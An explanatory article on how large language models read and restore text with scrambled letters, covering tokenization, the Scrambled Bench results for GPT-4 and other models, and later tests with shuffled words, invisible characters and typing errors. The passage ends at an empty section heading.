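# How language models read scrambled text, and what this shows about abilities nobody trained for

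## What scrambled text does to a language model's input

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some of these models can also repair text in which someone has shuffled the letters inside the words. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, a news sentence that began like this:

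> oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna no duySan ta atgsuAu ntaaNloi Gflo bClu

GPT-4 returned:

> Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament on Sunday at Augusta National Golf Club

GPT-4 also restored the rest of the sentence, a clause about Rahm's first green jacket and second major title. The result surprised people because GPT-4 receives text in ready-made chunks rather than letter by letter, and shuffling a word replaces its usual chunk with several different ones. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody deliberately trained GPT-4 to unscramble text. Human readers often struggle with text scrambled this thoroughly.

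### Tokens

The chunks are called tokens, and each is usually a word or a piece of a word. A fixed program called the tokenizer cuts every text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers build the tokenizer from a large body of text. In a common procedure called byte-pair encoding, they start with very small symbols and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new one, until the vocabulary (the list of permitted tokens) reaches the size they want. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000. According to the paper, most tokenizers work as compressors, giving a common word its own token and splitting a rarer one into pieces. A common misspelling can also get its own token. A tokenizer built on web text full of the typing error "teh" is more likely to hold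 "teh" as a single token than one built on carefully edited prose.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses a tokenizer that has "development" as one token. Swapping two neighbouring letters gives "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into four tokens: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Inserting an f gives "develfopment", which becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", even though "elf" has nothing to do with development. Shuffling all the letters is more disruptive than either change. In "nlevtpomeed", no long familiar stretch such as "devel" or "ment" survives, so the tokenizer can match only short pieces.

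The model receives the scraps as numbers, not as strings of letters. Each vocabulary entry has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a list of values adjusted during training. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives a real example in which "unbelievable" is 66917 as a single token, but 602, 8145, 179086 when split into "un", "bel" and "ievable". The spelling is the same both times, but nothing in the number 66917 indicates that the word starts with "un", the text of token 602.

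Shuffling a word's letters puts them in the wrong order and also splits the word into more tokens than usual. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates these two effects. Its tokenizer holds "young" as one token but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". For comparison, the researchers also fed in the correctly spelled word, forced into two tokens, "y" and "oung". If a model has trouble with "youneg" but handles "y" and "oung", the extra split cannot fully explain the trouble.

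A model has to learn spelling indirectly, from the contexts in which tokens appear. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly, although neither model had ever received the characters alongside the tokens. Both models are old and small, so this figure is a poor guide to what GPT-4 knows. One possible source of their spelling knowledge is inconsistency in how the tokenizer splits words. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) found that the same word is split in many ways, about 13 on average when both context and capitalisation vary. This variation could help a model learn during training to connect a whole-word token with its pieces.

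Developers can also give the model the letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes averaging each token's ordinary embedding with a second one computed from up to sixteen bytes of its spelling (a byte is the basic unit of stored text, roughly one per letter). A more thorough remedy is a model that reads bytes instead of larger tokens. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a method for converting finished models to this design with less than one percent of the usual training. Valentin Hofmann, one of the researchers who developed the method, says there that conventional models struggle to spell a word backwards.

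That is surprising given the Jon Rahm sentence, since reversing one known word seems easier than restoring a scrambled sentence. Part of the reason may be that a restored sentence consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, which a language model produces all the time, while a reversed word is a string that probably appeared rarely in its training data.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model runs through an enormous quantity of text, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The text itself supplies the right answer. The training objective is the quantity that training drives up or down. Here it is an average penalty, which training drives down:

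$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of predictions. With natural logarithms, the penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

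The formula doesn't mention letters or unscrambling, but learning about them can still lower a model's loss. If a web page contains a badly mistyped word and the rest of the paragraph depends on it, a model that has worked out the word will predict the rest a little better. Itzhak and Levy argue along these lines for spelling in general. They found that models given explicit spelling information learned to predict text at almost exactly the same rate as models without it, and concluded that ordinary training already pushes a model to learn as much spelling as the task requires.

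A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training makes it do so more reliably. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more probable. Both methods matter for scrambled text because "recover the original sentence" is a request. A model can fail because it cannot identify the words, or because it identifies them but does not follow the prompt.

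Researchers tested most of the main models in this literature after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. A score for GPT-4 therefore reflects all of its training and doesn't show what each stage contributed. Cao and colleagues could learn little about how OpenAI made GPT-4, or even how large it is. They did test several open models, including Llama-2 and Falcon, in both base and chat versions. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested only instruction-tuned versions of Llama.

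### Kinds of scrambling

The experiments use three scrambling methods from Cao and colleagues. Random scramble (RS) shuffles all the letters in 20, 50 or 100 percent of the words, and "RS" without a figure means 100 percent. Keep first (KF) leaves the first letter of every word in place and shuffles the rest. Keep first and last (KFL) leaves the first and last letters in place and shuffles the letters between them. Digits don't move, which is why "2023" is unchanged in the golf sentence.

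| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| None | How does the change affect tokenization? |
| RS, 100% | wHo deso teh chenga afctfe aotznoenitki? |
| RS, 50% | How deso the chenga affect aotznoenitki? |
| KF | Hwo deos teh cgnahe atfcef tnoezakotiin? |
| KFL | How deos the cnhgae acfeft tzoianektion? |
| Shuffled word order | How the affect does tokenization change? |
| Typing errors | How does the chagne affect tokeniztion? |

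Cao and colleagues supply the sentence and its fully scrambled, reordered and mistyped versions; the other rows apply their rules to it.

KF and KFL are milder than RS because they leave useful letters in place and leave more words unchanged. KFL, for example, cannot alter a word of three letters or fewer. Of the fourteen words quoted from the golf sentence, RS changes thirteen, KF can change eleven and KFL can change eight. When a model does better on KFL than on RS, some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra undamaged words around the damaged ones.

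All three recipes for scrambled text keep the words in order but rearrange letters within them. Shuffling the word order instead leaves each word intact, so the model receives mostly familiar tokens in an unfamiliar sequence. Typing errors do change the tokens, but they are usually small and so common that a model's training text will contain many of them, whereas people rarely type something like "aotznoenitki" by accident.

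Inserting extra characters into text poses a different problem from scrambling it. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* tests typing errors, shuffled letters, and text with several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. The invisible characters leave the original letters in order, so a model that can ignore them recovers the sentence. Ignoring characters does not help with a random scramble, because every character belongs to the word and the order is lost. Success on one kind of garbled text is therefore weak evidence about another. Single-word anagram puzzles are different again, because they have no surrounding sentence to help.

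KFL imitates the scrambling in a paragraph that spread online in September 2003. Citing Cambridge University, the paragraph claimed that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. The supposed effect was later named "typoglycemia", from "typo" and "hypoglycemia". Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research in the city and analysed the paragraph line by line. It is easier to read than its rule implies because many of its words are barely scrambled. In one sentence of fifteen words, eight are unchanged, and several of the rest have only two neighbouring letters swapped. Other sentences follow the rule just as strictly but are much harder to read. In one of his examples, "manslaughter" becomes "magltheuansr".

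The linguist Karen Stollznow (2026), in *Sramcbled wrods*, likewise calls the rule an oversimplification and attributes much of the readability to context and to the short words that stay intact. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) found that transposed letters nearly always make reading at least somewhat harder. People can read scrambled text within limits, but the popular account of this ability is wrong. It also covers only KFL, and the golf sentence breaks the rule in almost every word.

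### Can it, how does it, and did training reward it?

Discussions of results like the golf sentence often confuse three questions: whether the model can do the task, how it does it, and whether training rewarded it.

Comparing a model's output with the original sentence answers the first of these, for the models and scrambles tested. It doesn't show how the model restored the sentence, a criticism that Wei and colleagues make of earlier work, including that of Cao and colleagues. Two models could restore the same sentence in different ways. One might rebuild each word from its letters, while the other might recognise "2023" and "Meatsrs" and fill in much of the rest from what it had learned about golf. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the clues or measure what happens inside the models.

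Even if we knew the mechanism, we would not know why the model has it. To find out, we would need to know what was in the training text and what developers did in post-training, or train models under controlled conditions and compare them. Cao and colleagues suggest some possible causes (exercises in repairing damaged text, a huge corpus containing many kinds of error, and scale) but do not claim to have settled the question. Training may also explain only part of the ability. It may well have rewarded the model for making sense of "chagne" but never for making sense of "aotznoenitki", and we would then need to explain how the first skill extended to the second.

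## The 2023 benchmark: recovering sentences with every word scrambled

The golf sentence comes from Scrambled Bench, a set of tests that Cao and colleagues presented in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Earlier researchers had designed systems specifically to handle jumbled letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) lists some that treated a word as an unordered bag of characters, averaged its inner characters, or learned from reordered text. Cao and colleagues instead measured how much scrambling finished, general-purpose models could handle. BIG-bench, a big collection of tasks for language models, already had an unscrambling test, but it consisted of single-word anagrams.

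### Restoring a passage and answering a question about it

In the recovery task, the model is told that a sentence contains words with scrambled letters and has to give the original. The zero-shot version provides nothing else, while in the few-shot version the model first gets three solved examples from another dataset.

A model can fail to restore a scrambled sentence because it doesn't follow the instruction, so Cao and colleagues added a more ordinary task, multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage. One passage begins "A reGebr byba ulfaorm wsa titbudiserd ot soetsr", and the question is which type of product reached some US stores despite a recall. The question and its four possible answers are spelled normally. A model can choose "Baby formula" over "Salad dressing", "Ground beef" and "Whole milk" just by connecting it with "byba ulfaorm", which is much easier than restoring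 the whole passage.

A model might also restore a famous sentence from memory. To guard against this, Cao and colleagues used recent news. Their passages and questions come from *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022), which collects the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. They took the 419 items from 17 March to 4 August 2023, all later than the 14 March date of the GPT-4 version they tested, gpt-4-0314. Removing one duplicate left 418 passages for the recovery task. Removing 73 items whose evidence contained too little information to answer the question left 346 for the question task.

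This guards well against word-for-word recall, but the language of the news is still familiar. In the baby formula passage, GPT-4 had to turn "ADF" into "FDA". The order can't be worked out from the three letters alone, but it can be by knowing which American agency deals with contaminated food. People also use background knowledge when they read, so this isn't cheating, but it means that a high score doesn't measure only the skill of rearranging letters.

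Random scrambling also leaves clues to the original words. Spaces and punctuation stay in place, so the length of every word is known. Numerals stay intact. Capital letters move but remain capitals, which gives away the first letter of most names, such as the J in "oJn", the R in "amRh" and the T in "ermtnoTuna". Context often helps least with names, so this could matter quite a bit. A lower-case version of the test would show how much, but Scrambled Bench doesn't include one.

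### The recovery rate

Cao and colleagues score a restored passage by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Jon" and "oJn" are two edits apart, since one can delete the "o" and insert it again after the "J". From this they define the recovery rate, the share of the damage that the model undoes. Both versions of the paper print the formula with the two terms on top in the wrong order, so that a perfect restoration would score −100 percent. The results in the tables follow the intended formula:

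$$RR = \frac{\sum_i ED(o_i, s_i) - \sum_i ED(o_i, r_i)}{\sum_i ED(o_i, s_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the original passage, $s_i$ the scrambled one, $r_i$ the model's restoration, and $ED$ the edit distance between the two strings in brackets. A perfect restoration scores 100 percent, and copying the scrambled passage scores zero. Because the formula adds up the edits before dividing, long passages count for more than short ones.

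With every word randomly scrambled, the passages were on average about 135 edits away from their originals. GPT-4's zero-shot restorations were 5.47 edits away:

$$RR = \frac{135 - 5.47}{135} \approx 0.959$$

GPT-4 removed 95.9 percent of the damage, leaving an average of 5.47 edits per passage. That average could come from one wrong word in most passages, or from many errors in a few passages and none in the rest. The edit count also weights all characters equally, so a wrong name adds no more to it than a harmless change of wording of the same length.

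GPT-4 had its lowest recovery rate, 93.8 percent, on what should be the easiest setting, with only 20 percent of words scrambled. It left fewer errors there than at other settings, 1.69 edits per passage, but the scrambling had introduced only about 27. The lower rate may be due to GPT-4 sometimes changing a comma or a hyphen for reasons unrelated to scrambling. If it does this equally often at every setting, the changes lower the recovery rate five times as much when there are 27 edits to remove as when there are 135, with every word scrambled. About 0.7 such changes per passage would explain the whole difference between the two settings. This is a guess, because Cao and colleagues' tables don't include unscrambled passages, which would have measured the effect directly, but I'd expect something like it from any score that divides by the amount of damage.

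### How the models compare

Cao and colleagues tested nineteen models. The table shows the five best, with scores rounded to whole percentages. Falcon-180b and Llama-2-70b are open models. The "180b" and "70b" in their names mean 180 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Recovery, KFL | Recovery, KF | Recovery, RS | Recovery, RS, with three examples | Gain on questions, RS |
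|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | 86 | 78 | 73 | 66 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82 | 70 | 19 | 37 | 58 |
| Falcon-180b | 83 | 58 | below 0 | 13 | 28 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71 | 42 | below 0 | below 0 | 34 |

All five models repair most of the damage when the first and last letters stay in place, but their scores differ widely when every letter moves. GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, still repairs 77.9 percent of the damage, while the older text-davinci-003 repairs only 18.6 percent. The two open models score below zero because their restorations are further from the original than the scrambled text is. Falcon-180b's were on average 159 edits away and Llama-2-70b's were 181, compared with 135 for the scrambled text. A model can score below zero by getting words wrong or by writing past the end of the sentence, since each extra character counts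 as an edit.

Some of these failures had more to do with the prompt than with the scrambling. At 20 percent scrambling, three solved examples raised text-davinci-003's score from 44.5 to 80.1 percent. Three examples are very unlikely to have taught it to unscramble words, so it probably had much of the skill already and needed to be shown what the task was. Researchers call it elicitation when a tester chooses prompts, examples or tools to try to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation doesn't explain every failure. Llama-2-70b still scored below zero on fully scrambled text with the examples, and GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly worse with them than without.

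Chat training didn't help the open models either. On KFL text without examples, the base version of Llama-2-70b recovered 71 percent and its chat version 32 percent. For Falcon-180b, the figures were 83 and 61 percent. Yet the chat version of Llama-2-70b answered 96 percent of questions about clean passages correctly, compared with 88 percent for the base version. This is some evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't produce the skill by itself, but it's weak, because a chat model would also lose points for adding a friendly opening phrase to its answer.

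ByT5-xxl, one of the nineteen models, reads text as bytes. It scored below zero in every recovery setting, with and without examples. Access to individual letters is evidently not enough to recover scrambled sentences if a model hasn't learned to do this kind of task.

### Reading without restoring

Models differ in how well they answer the news questions even when the evidence is clean, so raw accuracy is a poor way to compare them. Cao and colleagues place each model's accuracy on a scale of its own, which they call relative performance gain:

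$$RPG = \frac{A_{scr} - A_{sub}}{A_{ori} - A_{sub}}$$

$A_{ori}$ is accuracy with the original evidence, $A_{scr}$ with scrambled evidence, and $A_{sub}$ with evidence in which random letters have replaced the real ones. GPT-4 scored 97.69 percent on the original evidence, 93.35 percent with every word scrambled and 62.14 percent with random letters:

$$RPG = \frac{93.35 - 62.14}{97.69 - 62.14} \approx 0.878$$

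GPT-4 got 338 of the 346 questions right with clean evidence, 323 with scrambled evidence and 215 with random letters. Clean evidence therefore let it answer 123 more questions correctly than random letters did, and scrambling reduced that gain by 15. Cao and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 keeping 87.8 percent of its original performance, but that figure is the share of the 123-question gain that it kept. It kept over 95 percent of its raw accuracy.

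The score with random letters is surprisingly high, given that blind guessing among four answers would get 25 percent. The replacement leaves numerals unchanged, which may give some answers away. Other questions can be answered without the passage. Kasai and colleagues estimate that about 12 percent of their quiz questions don't strictly require recent information, such as where a baseball player in the news was born. They found that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, got 44.9 percent right with no articles. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, quiz questions about events after its training data ended. It still did better than chance without evidence, probably because common sense rules out some of the wrong answers.

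Subtracting the random-letter score mostly corrects for this, but the result then depends on fewer questions than the total of 346 suggests. The effect is noticeable in the weaker models. Falcon-40b, for example, has a gain of 101.5 percent at 20 percent scrambling because it answered one more question correctly than it did with the clean text.

Llama-2-70b's result is harder to put down to luck. It answered 198 questions correctly with random letters, 235 with fully scrambled evidence and 306 with clean evidence. The scrambled passages therefore gave it 34 percent of the gain that clean ones did, although it could not restore them at all. So a model can get some information from a text it can't restore. Llama-2-70b may have only recognised a few words, or matched the letters of one answer to a scrambled name, which would have been enough to get the 37 extra questions right.

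GPT-4 has the opposite gap. It restored scrambled passages almost perfectly, but still answered 15 fewer questions correctly when the passages were scrambled. The question prompt may be part of the reason, because it ends with "the answer is", which pushes the model to choose at once, whereas in the recovery task GPT-4 could work through the passage as it wrote.

### Dialogues and maths problems

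Cao and colleagues repeated the question task on 1,025 questions about conversations from the DREAM dataset. With every word of the dialogue scrambled, GPT-4's relative gain was 82 percent, close to its result on the news. GPT-3.5-turbo dropped to 29 percent, text-davinci-003 to 18, Llama-2-70b to 14 and Falcon-180b to 10. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models' scores differ more on DREAM because its texts are longer and require more understanding. The questions are often about what someone will probably do next, which a model can't work out by matching one scrambled name to an answer.

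GPT-3.5-turbo's gain of 29 percent is probably too high. With random letters, the model got only 26 percent of the DREAM questions right, while guessing among three answers would get 33 percent. It may often have declined to choose. The low starting point inflates the gain, which would be about 21 percent if measured from 33 percent.

GPT-4 had the most trouble with arithmetic questions about the dialogues. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 46 percent, and it still scored 33 percent with random letters. The percentages fit a group of only 46 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On questions that required summarising a dialogue, where misreading a single word matters less, accuracy fell only from 98 to 90 percent.

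To test longer reasoning, Cao and colleagues used AQuA-RAT, a set of maths word problems with five answer choices each. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. The table shows accuracy when the worked examples were unscrambled and only the new problem was scrambled.

| Words scrambled in the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 |
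|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| 20% | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 68% | 41% | 41% |
| 100% | 64% | 30% | 27% |

GPT-4's score hardly changes, while the other two models' scores fall most of the way to the 20 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4's small drop may be due to chance. Its score rose from 67 to 70 percent when Cao and colleagues scrambled every word of the worked examples and left the new problem clean, and it scored highest, at 74 percent, when they scrambled a fifth of the words in both the examples and the problem. There is no obvious reason why scrambling would make a model better at maths, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

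The intact numerals help more in maths than anywhere else. In one worked example, a person travels at 20 kilometres an hour for 2.5 hours. A reader who understood almost none of the words could still multiply the two numbers and find 50 kilometres among the answers. But GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 did badly with the same numerals, so GPT-4 must have got some information from the words as well.

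GPT-4's written reasoning supports this. Given a scrambled problem about two machines that make yo-yos, it first wrote out the whole problem in normal spelling and then solved it correctly. In another problem, a train covers a quarter of its route at 100 miles an hour and then slows to 75. GPT-4 understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It worked out that the slower speed takes 1.33 times as long, but multiplied by 1.5, got 13.75 hours, and chose 13.5 from the list of answers. The right answer is 12.5. The benchmark scores this as a failure on scrambled text, even though GPT-4 had read the text correctly.

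### Which letters matter most

The three main kinds of scrambling can't show whether the first letter is more useful than the last, because they don't alter the same words. In the version of their paper posted online, Cao and colleagues added a fairer test. They compared four scrambles that all treat the same words, those with more than three letters, and that all keep two letters of each word in place. Only the choice of those two letters differs. For "planet" the results might look like this:

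| Letters kept in place | Example |
|---|---|
| Two at random | tlenap |
| The last and one other at random | neaplt |
| The first and one other at random | pntlea |
| The first and the last | penlat |

The models' scores generally rose in the order of the table. Keeping the first letter helped more than keeping the last, and keeping both helped most. On the recovery task, the differences were larger for the weaker models, as expected if GPT-4 can usually recover the sentence without the extra letters. Only the news questions broke the order, and their differences were small enough that chance could have changed it.

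If anything, this comparison understates the effect, because a letter chosen at random will sometimes be the first or the last, so the "random" scrambles get part of the benefit too. Cao and colleagues point out that human readers also rely on the outer letters, especially the first, but this doesn't mean that models and people recognise words in the same way. The first letter may narrow down the possible words more than the last one does. Or it may matter because leaving the start of a word alone could help to preserve its first token, which has no counterpart in human reading. The test controls for how many letters stay in place, but not for how the tokenizer splits the scrambled word.

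### One version of GPT-4

Cao and colleagues call full scrambling a serious challenge for other models and "often even for humans", but they didn't test any people. The comparison with human readers therefore relies on older reading studies and on the reader's own attempts to decipher the examples. All of the text was in English, and a language with longer words, or one whose writing system conveys more with each character, could give quite different results.

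The most striking finding also depends on a single closed model, GPT-4. Cao and colleagues therefore ran their probes and their fine-tuning experiment on open Llama-2 models, and GPT-4's size is unknown in their plot of scores against model size. The comparison with the open models is also slightly uneven, because they ran Falcon-180b in a compressed form that probably lowered its scores.

The experiment has become difficult to repeat exactly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, text-davinci-003 became unavailable on 4 January 2024, five weeks after Cao and colleagues posted their paper. A notice from Make, a company that sells automation software, titled *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, lists gpt-4-0314 among the models that OpenAI was to withdraw that day. Make's customers could keep the old name in their settings, but their requests would go to GPT-4.1.

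## Tests with other kinds of garbling and with newer models

Since Cao and colleagues' benchmark, researchers have tested other models and other ways of garbling text. They often use the same test, GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The model has to work out a number instead of picking one from a list, so a model that can't decipher any of the question scores close to zero.

### Moving letters, words and sentences

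In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called TypoBench from five existing test sets and ran eight models on it. They rearranged letters within words, words within sentences, and sentences within a passage. To rearrange letters, they shuffled all of them, shuffled only the inner ones, reversed the word, or moved just the first or last letter by one place. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that five of the models solved. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 are open models from Meta and Google, and the other three are OpenAI's.

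| Model | Clean | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Letters reversed | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 90 | 83 | 68 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 79 | 45 | 26 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 88 | 51 | 4 | 54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 78 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77 | 64 | 33 | 6 | 34 |

The results match the 2023 pattern. All five models keep most of their accuracy when the first and last letters stay in place, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is far ahead when every letter moves. It loses 9 points, whereas Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the five on clean problems, loses 46.

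Yu and colleagues also asked the models to restore the shuffled problems without solving them. GPT-4o scored 94 percent, GPT-3.5-Turbo 73 percent and Llama-3.1-70B 40 percent. But Llama-3.1-70B solved more of the shuffled problems than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, so it could use text that it couldn't restore, as Llama-2-70b did on the news questions.

Oddly, the open models do far worse on reversed words than on shuffled ones, even though reversing a word loses no information and one simple rule restores every word in the text. Llama-3.1-70B also scored just 16 percent when asked to restore the reversed text, so the difficulty isn't limited to maths. If these models worked by finding a rule and applying it, reversal should have been the easier case. A random shuffle often leaves a few letters together or in place, and it leaves one three-letter word in six unchanged. The open models may rely on what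 the shuffle leaves intact. GPT-4o restored reversed text slightly better than shuffled text, at 95 percent, though it solved fewer of the reversed problems.

Shuffling the words hurts GPT-4o much more than shuffling the letters does, while the two hurt the other four models about equally. A reader can often put the letters of a word back in order because few other words have the same letters. But if the words of "Tom paid Julie" are shuffled, even a skilled reader can't tell who paid whom.

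Yu and colleagues conclude that scrambling lowers accuracy more on tasks that require more logic. On average across all the rearrangements tested, the models kept 68 percent of their accuracy on GSM8K (maths problems), 82 percent on CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 96 percent on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). But with all letters shuffled, GPT-4o's accuracy on CSQA fell from 76 to 57 percent, twice its loss on GSM8K. CSQA questions don't come with a passage, so a model that misreads a key word has little other context to help it.

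BoolQ is also a lenient test, because guessing gets half the questions right. GPT-4o scored 91.3 percent both on the clean version and with every letter shuffled, and 93.5 percent when only the last letter of each word moved. Yu and colleagues treat gains like this as a sign that the models rely on statistics rather than anything like human understanding, but chance is a simpler explanation. With the 1,200 questions they list for BoolQ, luck alone would typically shift such a score by almost a point, and a slightly unlucky run on the clean version would make every garbled version look better by comparison.

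The finding about first letters is better supported. Moving the first letter did more harm than moving the last in 21 of 24 comparisons, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' test of which letters matter most. With one letter added or removed at the edge of each word, GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, kept on average 98.9 percent of its accuracy, and Gemma-2-2B, the weakest, kept 83.6 percent.

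The study is framed as a kind of psychology for language models, and it plots people's BoolQ scores beside those of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4. The broader comparison with human readers relies on older research, including work by Rayner and colleagues. People look at jumbled words more often and for longer, and GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 46.5 percent more input tokens and 18 percent more time when the inner letters were out of order. The parallel is weak because the tokenizer produces the extra tokens regardless of how difficult the text is for the model.

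### Invisible characters

*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* began in October 2025 as a study of one kind of garbling. The researchers inserted invisible characters after every visible character and every space. They used variation selectors, a set of 256 characters that normally tell a computer which version of a symbol to display. A person sees an ordinary maths problem, but the tokenizer has to split a string with invisible characters between all the letters. In the table, "Thinking" means that the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, which DeepSeek-Reasoner always does. The scores are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

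| Model | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

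On clean problems, the best model scores less than three points above the worst. With one invisible character after each visible one, the gap is almost 80 points. Neither the order of the models nor the size of the differences could have been predicted from the clean scores alone. The models also differed on programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese contest site. With three insertions, DeepSeek-Reasoner's contest score fell from 60.8 to 40.8, while Qwen3-30B's score in thinking mode fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

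The prompt explains part of Llama's low score, though the model family also seems to matter, since Qwen3-30B is less than half Llama's size and solved four times as many problems. When the researchers told Llama that the text contained meaningless invisible characters, its score with one insertion rose from 10.0 to 16.2 percent. When they also showed it one worked example, the score rose to 50.8 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from the prompting, as with text-davinci-003 on Scrambled Bench, but the example gave almost no help with two or three insertions. The researchers also wrote their prompts in Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen and in English for Llama, which slightly weakens the comparison between families.

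The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and larger models generally coped better. One of their examples compares Qwen3-32B, which solved 53.6 percent of problems with one insertion, with Qwen3-30B, which solved 43.4 percent, but these two models are almost equally large. The gap is probably because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them.

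The regularity of the noise also makes a large difference. When the researchers inserted the same invisible character every time, Qwen3-30B without thinking solved 67.1 percent of problems. When they drew from all 256, it solved 2.2 percent. Varying the number of insertions also made the task harder. Qwen3-30B scored 43.4 percent when they inserted exactly one character each time, but 25.8 percent when they inserted a random number from zero to two, which still averages one. In thinking mode, the scores were 57.5 and 45.7 percent. At an average of two insertions, the irregular version was no harder than the regular one, but by then the model was failing almost every problem.

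Inserting visible characters into text can reduce a model's accuracy more than inserting invisible ones. Adding a single capital A after each character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2 percent, which was lower than its accuracy with two. The researchers traced this to the tokenizer, which often merged a lone A with the neighbouring letters into a misleading token. When they forced the tokenizer to treat every character as a separate token, the anomaly disappeared.

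### Shuffled letters against heavy typing errors

For the version at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, the researchers added two kinds of garbling, shuffled letters and typing errors. Both change only words of more than two letters and leave numerals intact. The typing errors make four changes to each affected word: it loses one inner letter, has another character replaced by a similar one, has two neighbouring characters swapped and gains a random letter, so "world" might become "w0adl". The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that Qwen3-30B solved without thinking.

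| Share of words damaged | Letters shuffled | Four typing errors in each word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 30% | 71.6 | 48.2 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 29.5 |
| 70% | 51.3 | 12.2 |
| 100% | 40.7 | 1.1 |

"w0adl" is probably no harder for a person to read than "rodlw", but it's much harder for the model. Shuffling keeps every letter of the word and adds none, whereas the typing errors remove letters and add wrong ones, which may leave little of a short word intact. None of the four errors lowered the model's score by more than 40 points when applied alone. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which fits this explanation, since insertion keeps all the original letters.

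Qwen3-30B's score of 40.7 percent on fully shuffled text is close to the scores of the larger open models in TypoBench, and about half of GPT-4o's. So in 2026, some capable open models were still much worse at reading scrambled text than GPT-4 was in 2023. Thinking mode helps Qwen3-30B with this kind of damage as well. With 30 percent of words affected, its scores in thinking mode seem to have been 81.5 percent for shuffled letters and 61.6 percent for typing errors.

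*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* also examines whether longer texts are harder. The researchers put irrelevant background sentences before each problem. On clean text, the longest of these prefixes lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by only one point. With one invisible character after every visible one, accuracy fell from 43.4 percent without a prefix to 37.0, 28.9 and 5.2 percent as the prefixes grew. But when the letters were shuffled in 70 percent of words, the longest prefix raised accuracy from 51.3 to 58.3 percent. The undamaged words in the prefix may have given the model some idea of the subject.

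When every word is shuffled, the paper's text and table disagree about the effect of length. According to the text, longer problems do no harm, but in the table accuracy falls from 40.7 percent to about 1 percent with any prefix. A real drop that large would be strange after the gains at 70 percent. The table also lists 3.5 percent for a clean condition where the neighbouring scores are about 93, so the figures for shuffled text could also be errors.

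### Ordinary typing errors

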